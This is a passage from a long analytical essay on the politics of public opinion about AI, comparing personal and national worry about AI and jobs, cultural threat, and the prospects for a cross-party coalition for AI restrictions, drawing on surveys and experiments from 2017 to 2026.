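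This weakens the position, but less than the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, suggests. Someone campaigning for AI restrictions would use the pessimistic message, which raised demand for intervention and did not reduce willingness to sign. The experiment also left out party cues, and because the politician was fictional, respondents could not side with a leader they already supported. Each person read one short statement, whereas a real campaign repeats its message for months. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again in December 2024 and January 2025, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

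Willingness to sign a petition is a weak measure of action. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only around 3% signed when they reached the link at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Contrary to the average result, the statements increased polarisation among people with high occupational exposure to AI, people over 65 and people who disliked technology. If AI affects more jobs, the highly exposed group could grow, and campaigns could divide more people.

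### Is AI different from earlier economic shocks?

Imports and factory closures produced fierce political conflict, but in late 2024 parties in Europe and the United States were saying little about AI. Battiston and colleagues argue that parties don't yet know who the long-term winners and losers from AI will be, and so can't tell whose votes they would gain by taking up the issue. When a steelworks closes, by contrast, a politician knows which town has lost and can promise to help it.

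Their other reason is that parties had good grounds to wait. Populists do best with issues on which voters hold extreme views, but most people had mixed views of AI. Established parties of the left and right would normally respond with redistribution or regulation, but respondents who read about AI's dangers were not much more supportive of either than those who read about its benefits.

Politicians may also see AI differently from the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected technology to complement workers and preferred long-term policies, while constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers and wanted protection from immediate harm. Politicians in places with more experience of automation were less optimistic. Those elsewhere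 may become more willing to campaign against AI once they see how it affects their own voters.

The events of 2026 support only part of this account. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI policy "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election. Two years later, candidates in both parties were campaigning on AI in the midterms, contrary to the prediction that politicians would avoid the issue. The prediction that AI would not simply divide voters by party could still prove right. The 22-point gap between the parties on whether AI is moving too fast looks like the beginning of polarisation, but their supporters still agree about protecting workers and controlling AI, and neither party has a clear lead in trust.

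### A coalition of left and right

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, disagree about most things, including immigration, but they have appeared together as critics of AI. This suggests that opposition to AI could unite parts of both parties against the companies that build it, instead of setting one party against the other.

There is an audience for this among Republicans. Trump wants to speed up AI development, but 54% of his party's supporters told AP-NORC that it was moving too fast. They also hear conflicting messages. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has attacked AI as being "against the working man", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, has called for removing red tape. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested both messages on American voters without naming the speakers. It found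 that 44% agreed with Hawley's message, 35% with Sacks's, and 60% with a call by Pope Leo for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment".

Toscano and Stone wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. Their survey hid the speakers' names, so it measured the appeal of the words alone. Republicans who agreed with Hawley's sentence might have reacted differently if they had known that it contradicted the president's policy. The survey could not test this, which would require randomly showing the names to some respondents and hiding them from others.

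The coalition has already had an issue to organise around in Congress, a proposed ban on state AI laws. Republican leaders twice failed to insert the ban into bills that Congress had to pass, and Trump then signed an executive order telling his officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Blocking a law is easier than writing one, though, because opponents can have different reasons for opposing it. Supporters of Sanders and Bannon might agree on protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but disagree about environmental limits on data centres or competition with China.

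Unions protecting wages and conservatives protecting the national culture once formed a similar coalition against immigration. It broke up as the parties took opposite sides. An alliance against AI would face the same pressure if one party made restrictions part of its programme, since the other party's supporters would have a reason to reject them.

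## Is worry about AI and jobs personal or national?

A politician campaigning for AI restrictions could appeal to workers who worry about their own jobs or to anyone who worries about jobs across the country. If attitudes toward AI follow the immigration pattern, worry about the country should raise support for restrictions more than personal worry does. Polls show that national worry is much more common, but it could still have little influence on which policies people support.

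### More people expect harm to others than to themselves

*Substance or Spectacle* (Ford, 2026), a paper for the American think tank the Phoenix Center, uses Pew Research Center data to measure the gap between personal and national worry about AI. On 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pew asked workers how AI would affect workers generally, and them personally, over the next 20 years. Ford reports that nearly three in four were concerned about workers generally but only one in three about themselves. The main analysis leaves out people who were unsure, and its figures are 71% and 40%. Both are the shares of people who expected a "major impact", so they may include some optimists, such as a designer who expects AI to double her output.

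In a more recent poll, from March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, as TechSpot's *Americans using AI more but fear job losses* reports. Both figures had risen since Quinnipiac's previous poll on the subject, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew found a much smaller gap in *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), when it asked about AI's effects on society and on people's own lives without mentioning jobs.

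| Survey | Effect on people in general | Effect on oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 12–18 December 2022 | 71% of workers expected a major impact on workers | 40% of workers expected a major impact |
| Quinnipiac University, published 16 April 2025 | 56% of adults expected fewer jobs | 21% of workers feared for their own job |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society | 31% of adults expected it to be bad for them |
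| Quinnipiac University, published 30 March 2026 | 70% of adults expected fewer jobs | 30% of workers feared for their own job |

Other polls from 2026 give similar figures for jobs. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that 71% of American adults surveyed on 22–28 June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In September, Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 percentage points from a year earlier.

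The gap between national and personal worry existed before AI chatbots became popular. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed Americans and Germans before July 2022. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. In an experiment by the economist Colombe Ladreit, reminding people about automation raised their anxiety, but they still didn't feel that robots threatened them personally.

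It is tempting to conclude that people are deceiving themselves, but they could all be right. Suppose AI will eliminate one job in five and every worker knows whose jobs will go. All of them will expect fewer jobs, and four in five will correctly say that their own is safe. Ford makes the same point with a simple model:

concern for oneself = α + θ × concern for workers generally + controls

The estimate for θ was about 0.45, meaning that workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally were about 45 percentage points more likely to expect a major impact on themselves, other things being equal. The link was stronger among heavy users of AI. If everyone expected AI to affect them as it affects workers generally, θ would be 1. A lower figure could reflect either wishful thinking or real differences in risk, and because nobody yet knows the true risks, we can't tell which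 from the data. Ford also warns that θ describes only how the two concerns vary together, not whether one causes the other.

### Why the gap doesn't show which worry matters

Two hypothetical countries have 1,000 workers each. In both, 700 workers fear for jobs in the country and 300 fear for their own jobs. Both counts include the 280 workers who have both fears. The table shows how many in each group support AI restrictions.

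| What they worry about | Workers | Support in country A | Support in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 280 | 40% | 30% |
| Jobs in the country only | 420 | 45% | 60% |
| Their own job only | 20 | 70% | 35% |
| Both | 280 | 75% | 65% |
| All workers | 1,000 | 52.5% | 52.5% |

In country A, worry about one's own job raises support for restrictions by 30 percentage points, while worry about the country raises it by only 5. In country B, the effects are reversed. A poll that reported only how many people had each worry and how many wanted restrictions would give identical results for both countries.

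Comparing people who worry about the country with people who don't is also misleading. In country A, 57% of those who worry about the country support restrictions, compared with 42% of everyone else, a difference three times the true effect. Many people who worry about the country also fear for their own jobs, and they want restrictions mostly because of that fear. Researchers have to measure both worries in the same people to separate their effects.

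Total support does depend on how many people have each worry. If worry about the country disappeared from country A, support would fall by 3.5 points (70% of workers × 5 points). If personal worry disappeared, it would fall by 9 points (30% of workers × 30 points). If 700 people worry about the country and 300 about themselves, personal worry has to raise support about 2.3 times as much per person to contribute equally to the total.

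### Surveys of who wants regulation

Oxford political scientists Grant, Green and Evans designed surveys in Britain and the United States for *New Technology, New Employment Threat*. They compared "pocketbook" considerations, measured by people's exposure to AI at work, with "sociotropic" concerns about the nation's economy, labour market and democracy. They chose these two countries because Britain has a stronger tradition of government intervention in the economy.

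*Occupational Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Increases Support for AI Regulation*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of European Public Policy* listed by Nuffield College, states one result in its title. This result differs from the research on immigration, where workers facing more competition were generally no more opposed than others. The prediction that sociotropic worry, or worry about the country, matters more could still hold, because exposure could raise support for regulation while sociotropic worry raises it even more.

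*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reached a different result in a survey of seven countries. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI requires regulation, and people in different occupations gave similar answers. Support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it, but it did not differ by political ideology.

The two results may differ because of what the researchers measured. A single occupational group can include people with very different exposure to AI, since translators and surgeons are both professionals. The statement that AI "requires regulation" is also so easy to agree with that people may do so for very different reasons. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that people in all occupations share the concern about jobs. If so, self-interest could be strong in every occupation without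 producing any difference between them.

Other researchers doubt that fear of replacement matters much. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that this fear appears to have "limited explanatory power" for people's attitudes to AI. The paper argues that many experiments exaggerate its importance by prompting people to imagine losing their jobs. This is a fair criticism of those experiments, but some researchers have instead let people see what AI can do.

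### What happens when people see AI do the work

In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts complete three tasks between 19 and 28 July 2023: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The best performers in each group earned a bonus. Everyone then answered questions about their job, AI and government policy.

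Haslberger and colleagues found that using ChatGPT did not, on average, make people think they were more likely to lose their job. It made them 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They also became more supportive of government-funded training and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers had expected more support for government help, but they had also expected users to become more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI.

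Haslberger and colleagues infer that using ChatGPT made people think about workers who might lose out, even though they felt safe themselves. The abstract published in 2025 made a narrower claim about policy, that using AI strengthened support for policies such as training. The move to the left may partly be an effect of question order, since respondents placed themselves on the left–right scale after answering questions on social policy, and some may have wanted to sound consistent.

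The sociotropic explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it only after designing the experiment, and they did not ask respondents how much they worried about other people. Someone who has just found ChatGPT useful might also want the government to pay for her own training in it.

The average result for job risk also hides differences between groups. Among people without a degree, 6% of the control group and 14% of ChatGPT users thought they would probably lose their job to someone with better technological skills. Views on social policy also changed more in this group than among graduates. Among women, ChatGPT users were less likely than the control group to fear losing their job this way (7% against 13%) and less supportive of unemployment benefits. Among men, ChatGPT users were higher on both measures, although the difference in fear was only 2 points. So support for government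 help tended to rise and fall with personal fear, as self-interest would predict. The groups are small and several of the differences could be due to chance, but they make it harder to read the experiment as clear evidence of sociotropic concern.

The experiment gives even less support to the idea that sociotropic worry leads to AI restrictions. If using ChatGPT did make people more concerned about others, they responded by supporting training, an adjustment policy, and became less keen on limits. The fieldwork is also more than three years old. Haslberger told the University of St.Gallen that "self-interest is a powerful motivation", and the university's article says that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI improves and the winners and losers become clearer.

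### Showing people the threat to their own job

Anelli and colleagues (2025) made the threat more personal by showing people videos of a language model performing a core task from their own occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for redistribution. A bookkeeper who watches AI reconcile accounts learns about her own work, whereas most of the British participants probably didn't think of improving an email as the core of their job.

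Similar experiments on automation in general have had mixed results on which policies people support. According to Haslberger and colleagues, Gallego and co-authors (2022) found that telling people in Spain about technological risks made them more supportive of slowing technological change but not of compensating those who lost out. Baobao Zhang's messages about automation, which did not change views on immigration and trade, also did not change which policies people wanted, even when the messages described the risk to a person's own job.

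Golin and Rauh told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. This affected how much taxation and how many handouts the workers wanted. It also made them more likely to say they would join a union for protection, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. The effects came mostly from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. This is strong evidence of self-interest, because a general message about technology would not have affected mainly the people who had underestimated their own risk.

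In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko expected both self-interest and concern for society as a whole to shape people's views on regulating AI. They tested this by giving people information about how technology would affect different kinds of work. Self-interest had only a modest effect on average, but a strong one among people who knew a lot about technology. This fits the finding on American technology workers, who reacted to foreign programmers they could recognise as rivals. If more people learn what AI can do in their line of work, the average effect of self-interest should grow.

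A message about someone's own job can also change her view of how AI will affect jobs across the country. A translator who learns that AI can translate contracts may conclude that lawyers and accountants are at risk too. Researchers could separate personal worry from national worry by showing some people a video about their own occupation and others a video about somebody else's. If both videos raised support for restrictions equally, national worry would be the better explanation.

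### Good for the economy, bad for workers

People who judge AI by its effect on the country might care about national income or about what happens to workers. These can move in opposite directions, since a company that benefits from AI may still lay people off. In *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, Heinrich, Archer and Witko propose that people judge AI by the layoffs. They designed two linked survey experiments in Britain and the United States, using news stories about companies that respondents would know from their own region. One part examines which stories people choose to read, and the other examines how the stories affect their feelings about AI.

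Suppose one local insurer grows quickly by using AI but lays off 300 claims handlers, while another keeps all its staff but loses business to competitors that use AI. Someone concerned about the region's economy should worry more about the second insurer. Heinrich and colleagues expect people to worry more about the first, because layoffs attract attention whether or not a company is thriving. They also expect this worry to influence which policies people want. If they are right, AI could lose public support even while raising national income, including among people who did not lose their jobs.

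This would be a sociotropic reaction, but slightly different from the one found in research on immigration. In the 11-country experiment on immigration, people seemed to prefer engineers to labourers because they expected engineers to contribute more to the economy. AI may contribute a great deal to the economy and still alarm people because of its effects on workers.

### Exposed workers aren't always fearful

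Many workers in exposed occupations don't feel threatened by AI, although researchers who use occupational exposure to measure self-interest assume they do. In a representative survey in Great Britain, 24% of workers expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to gain (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025, *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*). These expectations correlated with expert estimates of exposure but also varied with education, gender, age and employment sector.

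An exposure score describes the tasks in an occupation, but a worker is trying to predict what her employer will do. Two programmers can have the same score even if one is a senior engineer who checks code written by AI and the other is a recent graduate who used to write the kind of code AI now produces. The score also leaves out how much more software customers would buy if prices fell, and whether the employer is a start-up or a government department that rarely dismisses anyone.

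High exposure has not so far meant mass job losses either. Tang (2026), in the policy brief *Who is Afraid of AI*, lists data analysts, software developers and translators among the most exposed workers, and construction labourers and nursing aides among the least. The brief's baseline estimates show no detectable effect of AI exposure on firms' total employment. Highly exposed workers who feel secure may therefore have good reason to.

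*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many workers in Western Europe whose jobs are exposed to AI expect to benefit from it. Workers have less need for help from the state if they think AI will make them more productive and raise their pay by enough to outweigh the risk of being replaced. Using surveys and experimental data, the paper finds that workers in more exposed occupations are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Earlier forms of automation, which mostly displaced workers, tended to push opinion the other way.

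This can be consistent with the finding by Grant and colleagues that exposure increases support for AI regulation. An accountant with a good salary may want rules that keep AI from signing off accounts, but oppose higher taxes to support people who lose their jobs. Regulation could protect her job, while redistribution would cost her money unless she lost that job. The experiments by Anelli and Gallego are consistent with this, since both affected opinion on restricting technology but not on compensating people for its effects, though Golin and Rauh's result is an exception.

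A study that asks only about redistribution may therefore miss the role of self-interest in opinion on AI. Green and colleagues found that people who expected to win and people who expected to lose supported redistribution about equally, but differed over immigration and over investment in education and training.

### National worry may be personal worry in disguise

Someone whose job is safe still has a personal interest in the national job market. Suppose an accountant thinks she has a 5% chance of losing her job this year. If she could find another in three months, her expected loss is 0.15 months' pay (0.05 × 3). If AI makes jobs so scarce that the search would take a year, her expected loss is 0.6 months' pay, four times as much, even though her job is no less secure. She could truthfully tell a Quinnipiac pollster that she expects fewer jobs but isn't worried about her own, and still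 want AI restricted for her own sake.

Many people also worry about their families. A King's College London survey published in May 2026 found particular concern about young workers in Britain, according to Euronews (2026). A retired man has no job to lose, but he may still worry about AI if his granddaughter can't find her first job as a programmer. Grant, Green and Evans have studied how worries about younger relatives' finances shape older people's politics, though not in relation to AI. A survey that divides worries into "my job" and "the country" misses both this concern for family and concern about the cost of living, although the effect on prices mattered at least as much as jobs to respondents in Magistro and colleagues' experiment.

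This does not explain all national worry, because people can object to an unfair division of the gains from AI without expecting to lose anything themselves. In the King's survey, only 7% of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would be shared fairly, and two-thirds of respondents other than employers expected the gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and corporations. Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI driven job disruption* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the public wanted tighter regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation.

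A statistical model can also credit national worry with opposition that began as fear for one's own job, and the error can be large. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, worry about one's own job directly raises support for AI restrictions by 0.10. It also raises worry about the country by 0.50, and each point of worry about the country raises support by 0.30. The full effect of personal worry is then:

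0.10 + (0.50 × 0.30) = 0.25

In a model that includes both worries, the estimated effect will be 0.10 for personal worry and 0.30 for worry about the country. National worry will seem three times as important, although the full effect of personal worry, including its effect through national worry, is almost as large. The influence may also run the other way, if news about the country makes people afraid for their own jobs. Surveying the same people several times would help researchers see which worry tends to rise first.

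So the immigration finding applies only partly to AI. People are more likely to expect harm to the country than to themselves, but workers' own exposure to AI seems to affect their views on regulating it, whereas competition from immigrants mostly did not affect views on immigration. Personal worry is also spreading. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, expecting fewer jobs was about 2.7 times as common as fearing for one's own, and by March 2026 the ratio had fallen to 2.3. If the ratio keeps falling, personal worry could matter as much as worry about the country with a smaller effect on each person than it would need now.

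## Does AI provoke anything like cultural threat?

If attitudes toward AI follow the immigration pattern, symbolic threat should raise support for AI restrictions more than realistic threat does. One objection is that immigrants may bring a different language, religion and customs, whereas a chatbot has no religion or customs and answers Americans in fluent American English. If cultural threat requires a foreign culture, AI poses no such threat, and opposition to AI should stem from concerns about jobs, bills and safety.

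But a symbolic threat doesn't have to come from foreigners. AI could pose one by making people feel less special as humans, taking over roles they think only a person should fill, or giving power to companies whose values they reject. Researchers have found signs of each reaction but have barely tested whether any of them makes people want AI restricted.

### Threats to human distinctiveness

Machines that seem to think for themselves may unsettle people's sense of what makes humans different. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) tested this with robots. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots doing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots found robots in general more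 threatening to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness, and were more opposed to robotics research.

Both kinds of threat helped to explain this opposition, but realistic threat was often more strongly linked to it. This counts against the prediction, since opposing research on a technology is close to wanting it restricted. However, the study's design may have favoured realistic threat, because a robot that can ignore orders is frightening regardless of what it implies about human uniqueness. An obedient robot that wrote moving poetry might have threatened people's identity more than their safety.

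Generative AI comes closer to that case. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) adapted the same kind of threat questions for AI video. Their 138 participants, nearly all Italian and mostly women, watched a nine-second clip of a basketball and a hoop. Some saw a flawless clip that the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a professional video maker. Others saw a flawed clip, either an AI video in which the ball passed impossibly through the rim or a shaky human one. The journal received the paper in November 2025, so the fieldwork is more than a year old.

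Participants who thought AI had made the clip scored 4.20 out of 7 on identity threat, and those who thought a human had made it scored 3.53. Flaws in the clip made no significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly on realistic threat, which suggests that AI can make people feel less special without making them more afraid for their jobs.

The experiment doesn't show that identity threat matters more, because beliefs about job losses may be too settled for a short clip to change. Neither threat predicted whether participants intended to use AI tools once Gabbiadini and colleagues accounted for intergroup anxiety, the unease people feel about dealing with another group, in this case AI. And someone who avoids AI tools may not want to stop others from using them.

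### Jobs that people want to keep human

Some people object to AI in a particular role however well it performs. A churchgoer may refuse to confess to a machine even if its advice is wise. Simon Friis and James Riley tried to measure such objections in *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Each person rated ten occupations chosen at random (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, *Morally Repugnant AI?*). Respondents said whether AI should take over an occupation's core tasks, given what it can do now. They then answered again while imagining AI that did those tasks better than humans and at much lower cost.

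A majority supported automation in 30% of occupations with current AI, and in 58% if AI were better and cheaper. So for more than a quarter of occupations, majority support depended on AI's performance and cost.

Friis and Riley also asked how far people agreed with seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the answers into a moral repugnance score from 1 to 7. About 12% of occupations were off-limits on principle. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists clergy (5.91), childcare workers (5.86) and marriage and family therapists (5.64) among the highest scores, and search marketing strategists (2.31) and file clerks (2.17) among the lowest.

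The 12% figure may be too low. Friis and Riley counted an occupation as repugnant only if the 95% confidence interval for its average score lay entirely above the midpoint of 4. Each occupation received about 25 ratings (23,570 ÷ 940). If an occupation's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the margin of error is about 0.7, so its average would have to exceed 4.7. A larger survey could detect milder objections.

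However, some of these objections may really be doubts about performance. Respondents had to imagine a machine that outperformed a therapist, and some may not have believed it possible. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to suspect this. The researchers surveyed 500 people in each of the 20 countries about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job required eight traits, including warmth, sincerity and fairness, and how far AI could display those traits at its full potential.

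People feared AI more in jobs that require traits they thought it lacked. Suppose someone rates the sincerity a religious worker needs at 90 out of 100, the sincerity a manager needs at 60, and AI's potential for sincerity at 30. The gap is 60 points for the religious worker and 30 for the manager, so she should be more afraid of an AI priest than of an AI manager. Differences between countries in these ratings also helped predict where people feared AI most. If this explanation is right, people who came to see AI as sincere could become less opposed to AI priests.

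*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, suggests that opposition on principle is common among AI's critics. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary of the paper's findings. In representative surveys of Americans, most opponents of AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. Their moral objections to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions also tended to occur together, as if they reflected a single attitude to AI.

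This is compatible with Friis and Riley's results because the two papers describe different people. Committed opponents may reject AI on principle, while the wider public may mostly care whether it works. People may also overestimate how firm their views are. They can easily tell an interviewer that no evidence would change their minds, but Friis and Riley measured how support changed when they described a better machine.

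Moral objections are the closest thing to a cultural reaction in this research. Respondents rated randomly chosen occupations, so few were defending their own jobs. But these objections would support keeping AI out of churches, nurseries and therapists' offices more than slowing it everywhere. They would do little to protect file clerks and marketing strategists, however exposed their work is to AI. Friis and Riley found that occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionate shares of white and female workers.

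### The companies behind AI

People who feel no unease about machines may still resent those who own them. Tech Policy Press' *Why College Graduates and Pope Leo See Through the AI Sales Pitch* criticises a belief that AI will soon make human labour unnecessary and leave a "San Francisco elite" of researchers, investors and founders on top. Such language gives AI's opponents a human outgroup, defined by where its members live and what they believe. Unlike most immigrants, these people are rich and powerful, so hostility toward them resembles populist anger at elites more than fear of newcomers.

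In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think that many people already see AI in this way. In June 2025, they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were more worried. Other research shows that poorer people trust institutions less. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people who feel the system is failing them see AI as part of that system. This is plausible, but they are campaigners looking for ways to mobilise the public, and poorer people may distrust institutions and worry about AI for separate reasons.

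In a smaller survey for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI (*Study Report*). Concentration of power ranked fifth and inequality eleventh. Conservatives were somewhat less concerned than progressives about inequality (a correlation of −0.22), but political views had no notable link with concern about concentrated power. A politician who attacked AI companies for their power might therefore reach more conservatives than one who attacked them for their wealth.

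Hostility to AI companies only partly reflects symbolic threat. People who expect a few companies to take most of the income from AI are worried about money, which is a realistic threat. The threat is symbolic when people object to the founders' values, for example because they think the founders despise ordinary work or want to replace friendship with software. Many critics make both complaints, and none of these surveys tested which one leads people to support restrictions.

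### Job loss compared with other worries

In the Clearer Thinking survey, job loss ranked fourth among people's worries about AI, behind misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. The ranking is approximate, since the margin of error for job loss overlapped with that of at least one of the top three.

| Rank | Concern | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Both |
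| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Mainly realistic |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Both |
| 4 | Job loss | Mainly realistic |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Both |
| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI | Both |
| 11 | Inequality | Mainly realistic |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | Mainly symbolic |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Mainly symbolic |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Mainly symbolic |

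The right-hand column is an interpretation and was not part of the survey. On this reading, some non-economic worries outrank job loss, but they are mostly about deception and coercion. The worries closest to a fear of cultural decline, such as people falling in love with chatbots, ranked near the bottom, though respondents were on average at least "somewhat concerned" about everything except the possibility that AI might suffer. The list did not include the worry that AI makes humans less special.

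Relationships with AI worried religious and spiritual people more than others, a possible sign of a cultural divide. But the correlations were only about 0.2, and being religious did not predict concern about AI overall.

People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in answers. Similarly, one attitude seemed to lie behind moral objections to both AI art and AI lawyers. As in research on immigration, the specific worries may therefore result from a general dislike of AI rather than cause it.

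People's level of worry about an issue is also a poor guide to whether it would move them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction the least. The messages about jobs concern a realistic threat, but those about children are harder to classify, because a parent may fear that a chatbot will endanger a child or that it will replace the child's friends.

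Older research gives more weight to values. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The survey measured four "cultural values": individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. It also asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they wanted it managed carefully or regulated by the government. The researchers then compared a full statistical model with versions that left out the direct influence of either cultural values or perceived benefit.

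| Model | Variation explained in support for government regulation | Variation explained in support for careful management |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Without cultural values | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| Without perceived benefit | 19.0% | 22.0% |

People's cultural values predicted their views on regulation much better than the perceived benefit of AI did. Leaving cultural values out of the model more than halved the variation it explained, while leaving out perceived benefit made little difference.

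This supports the cultural explanation less than it seems to, because holding a cultural value is different from feeling a cultural threat. Someone can have egalitarian views about society without thinking that AI endangers their way of life. In 2021, egalitarians tended to support AI more than other people did. The questions on scepticism about technology also mixed several complaints, such as that technology has become dangerous and that new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives. Older and more conservative respondents were less keen on AI, but they were also less supportive of the government regulating it.

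### No direct comparison of the two threats

No published study appears to measure symbolic and realistic threat from AI separately and compare how well they predict support for AI restrictions. Złotowski and colleagues came closest, but they studied opposition to robotics research. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz measured both kinds of threat among people worried about automation, but they asked about threats from immigrants rather than AI.

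*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) did ask about policies to ban advanced AI development. Across four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful were also more supportive of caution (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). But the measures combined realistic and symbolic threats, and the paper acknowledges that separating them may be critical. Describing an AI as autonomous made people see it as more harmful but did not make them more supportive of restrictive policies. So these correlations do not show that making AI seem more threatening would increase support for restrictions.

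A survey could fill the gap by measuring both threats on the same scale and comparing their effects on support for restrictions, but those effects may be hard to separate. In the basketball experiment, the two threats had a correlation of 0.80. A correlation of *r* between two predictors multiplies the standard errors of their estimated effects by 1 ÷ √(1 − *r*²), which is about 1.7 here. Researchers would therefore need nearly three times as many respondents for the same precision as if the threats were unrelated.

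Measurement error also makes the overlap look smaller than it is. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, which measure how consistently people answer each scale's questions. The reliabilities were 0.82 and 0.87, so the corrected correlation is 0.80 ÷ √(0.82 × 0.87), or about 0.95. In that small sample, people who thought AI threatened jobs almost always thought it threatened human uniqueness too.

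An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly varying each threat separately. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) did this with simulated agents. Symbolic threat could drive hostility between groups when material danger was low, but it mattered less than realistic threat once the agents perceived one. If people react to AI in the same way, cultural objections should matter most while few people have lost work, and fear for jobs should matter more if layoffs spread. The simulation is weak evidence for this, because its agents may partly reproduce what humans have written about group conflict, and it did not test reactions to AI.

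### A job is more than an income

Even a good experiment may not completely separate economic threat from cultural threat when people's work is at stake. An illustrator who reads that AI can draw may fear for her income and also feel that her skill has lost its value. The rule in Hollywood writers' contract that AI does not count as a writer protects both their fees and their standing as authors.

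Downes and colleagues found a similar mixture when they asked academics and communications professionals which uses of AI they would accept. One academic would let AI suggest key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". Her objection was about authorship, but a lecturer who contributes nothing would also be easy to replace.

A threat to status doesn't always make people reject a machine. In a laboratory experiment with 104 people and an online one with 589, Grundke had participants work with a robot or a simulated AI that could do job tasks better than humans. Participants felt their status was under threat, but those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with the machine, contrary to the study's hypothesis. Workers may turn to a machine that outperforms them because they find it useful or don't want to fall behind.

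AI can also make work less meaningful before anyone loses a job. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a public demonstration of a machine can lower the value of human work, even in companies that never buy the machine. The developer may profit from this, because customers will pay more for the machine when the human alternative is worth less. The illustrator might keep her job and salary but take less pride in her drawings. A survey that asked only whether she feared a layoff would miss this reason for opposing AI.

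One way to separate her motives is to ask whether she would still want AI restricted if the government guaranteed her current income for life. If not, the threat she felt was mainly realistic. If so, money was not her main concern, and adjustment policies such as retraining or income support would do little to change her mind.

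## Which groups and countries want AI restricted?

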